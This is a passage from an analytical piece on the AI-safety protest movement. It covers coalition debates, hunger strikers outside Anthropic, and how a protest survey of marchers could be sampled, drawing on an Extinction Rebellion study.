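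Public statements attract a wider range of supporters than marches do. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles published in 2026, has supporters from trade unions, religious groups and both the left and the right of American politics. When a union or a church signs, however, its leaders make the decision, and its members may not know about it. About 800 writers, artists and musicians signed another statement, Stealing Isn't Innovation, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*, but that campaign is about copyright, so its signatures don't show who fears extinction.

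People in the movement disagree about whether they want these newcomers. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that a broad coalition would drop existential risk in favour of whatever draws a crowd. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that talk of extinction will never bring out hundreds of people, but that jobs, children and data centres will. PauseAI's march in November suggests that McCoy was too pessimistic, since it drew hundreds with a message about superintelligence. Some of what marchers say supports Leicht's worry. Attendance also becomes weaker evidence of what marchers believe as a march includes more causes.

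Even among those who expect the worst, few still take personal risks for the movement. On 2 December Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes the gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic action. Callender, Trazzi and Reichstadter are exceptions. Nobody has studied what sets them apart from the thousands who share their forecast, which is much the same question McAdam asked about Mississippi.

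### How researchers sample a crowd

All this evidence about marchers comes from journalists' impressions and organisers' figures. No research team seems to have published a survey of people at an AI protest, though there is a well-tested way to conduct one.

In a protest survey, one researcher chooses whom to approach by a fixed rule, for example every tenth person in every fifth row of the march, and a second hands that person a questionnaire to complete at home. Researchers split the work because interviewers who choose for themselves tend to approach people who look friendly or resemble them. Most people never return the questionnaire. To find out how those who do differ from those who don't, the team also asks some of the people it approaches a few questions on the spot, which hardly anyone refuses. If half of the people interviewed in the street are under 30 but only a quarter of those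 who return the questionnaire are, the researchers know that young people are underrepresented and can correct for it.

Clare Saunders, Brian Doherty and Graeme Hayes surveyed people at Extinction Rebellion's London protests in 2019 for *A New Climate Movement?* (2020). They found that the protesters were highly educated, largely middle-class and concentrated in the south of England, and that many had little experience of direct action. Parkin's profile of CND supporters half a century earlier was similar. Since Pull the Plug has a founder and several members from Extinction Rebellion, its marchers may well look similar too. PauseAI's might look more like LessWrong readers, or might have before September.

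A march of 300 people is small for this method. If a third of them returned the questionnaire, the researchers would have 100 answers, too few to say much about any subgroup, so they would have to approach nearly everybody. The November march in London would have been large enough. Even a good survey of marchers leaves out the people who stayed at home, but PauseAI could find some of them because it has the names of the 681 people who volunteered in Coxon's week. Some of the volunteers who live near London came to the march on 21 November and others did not. Researchers could come very close to McAdam's design by asking both groups whom they knew in PauseAI before they signed up, what they had read about AI and whether they had lost work in the past year.
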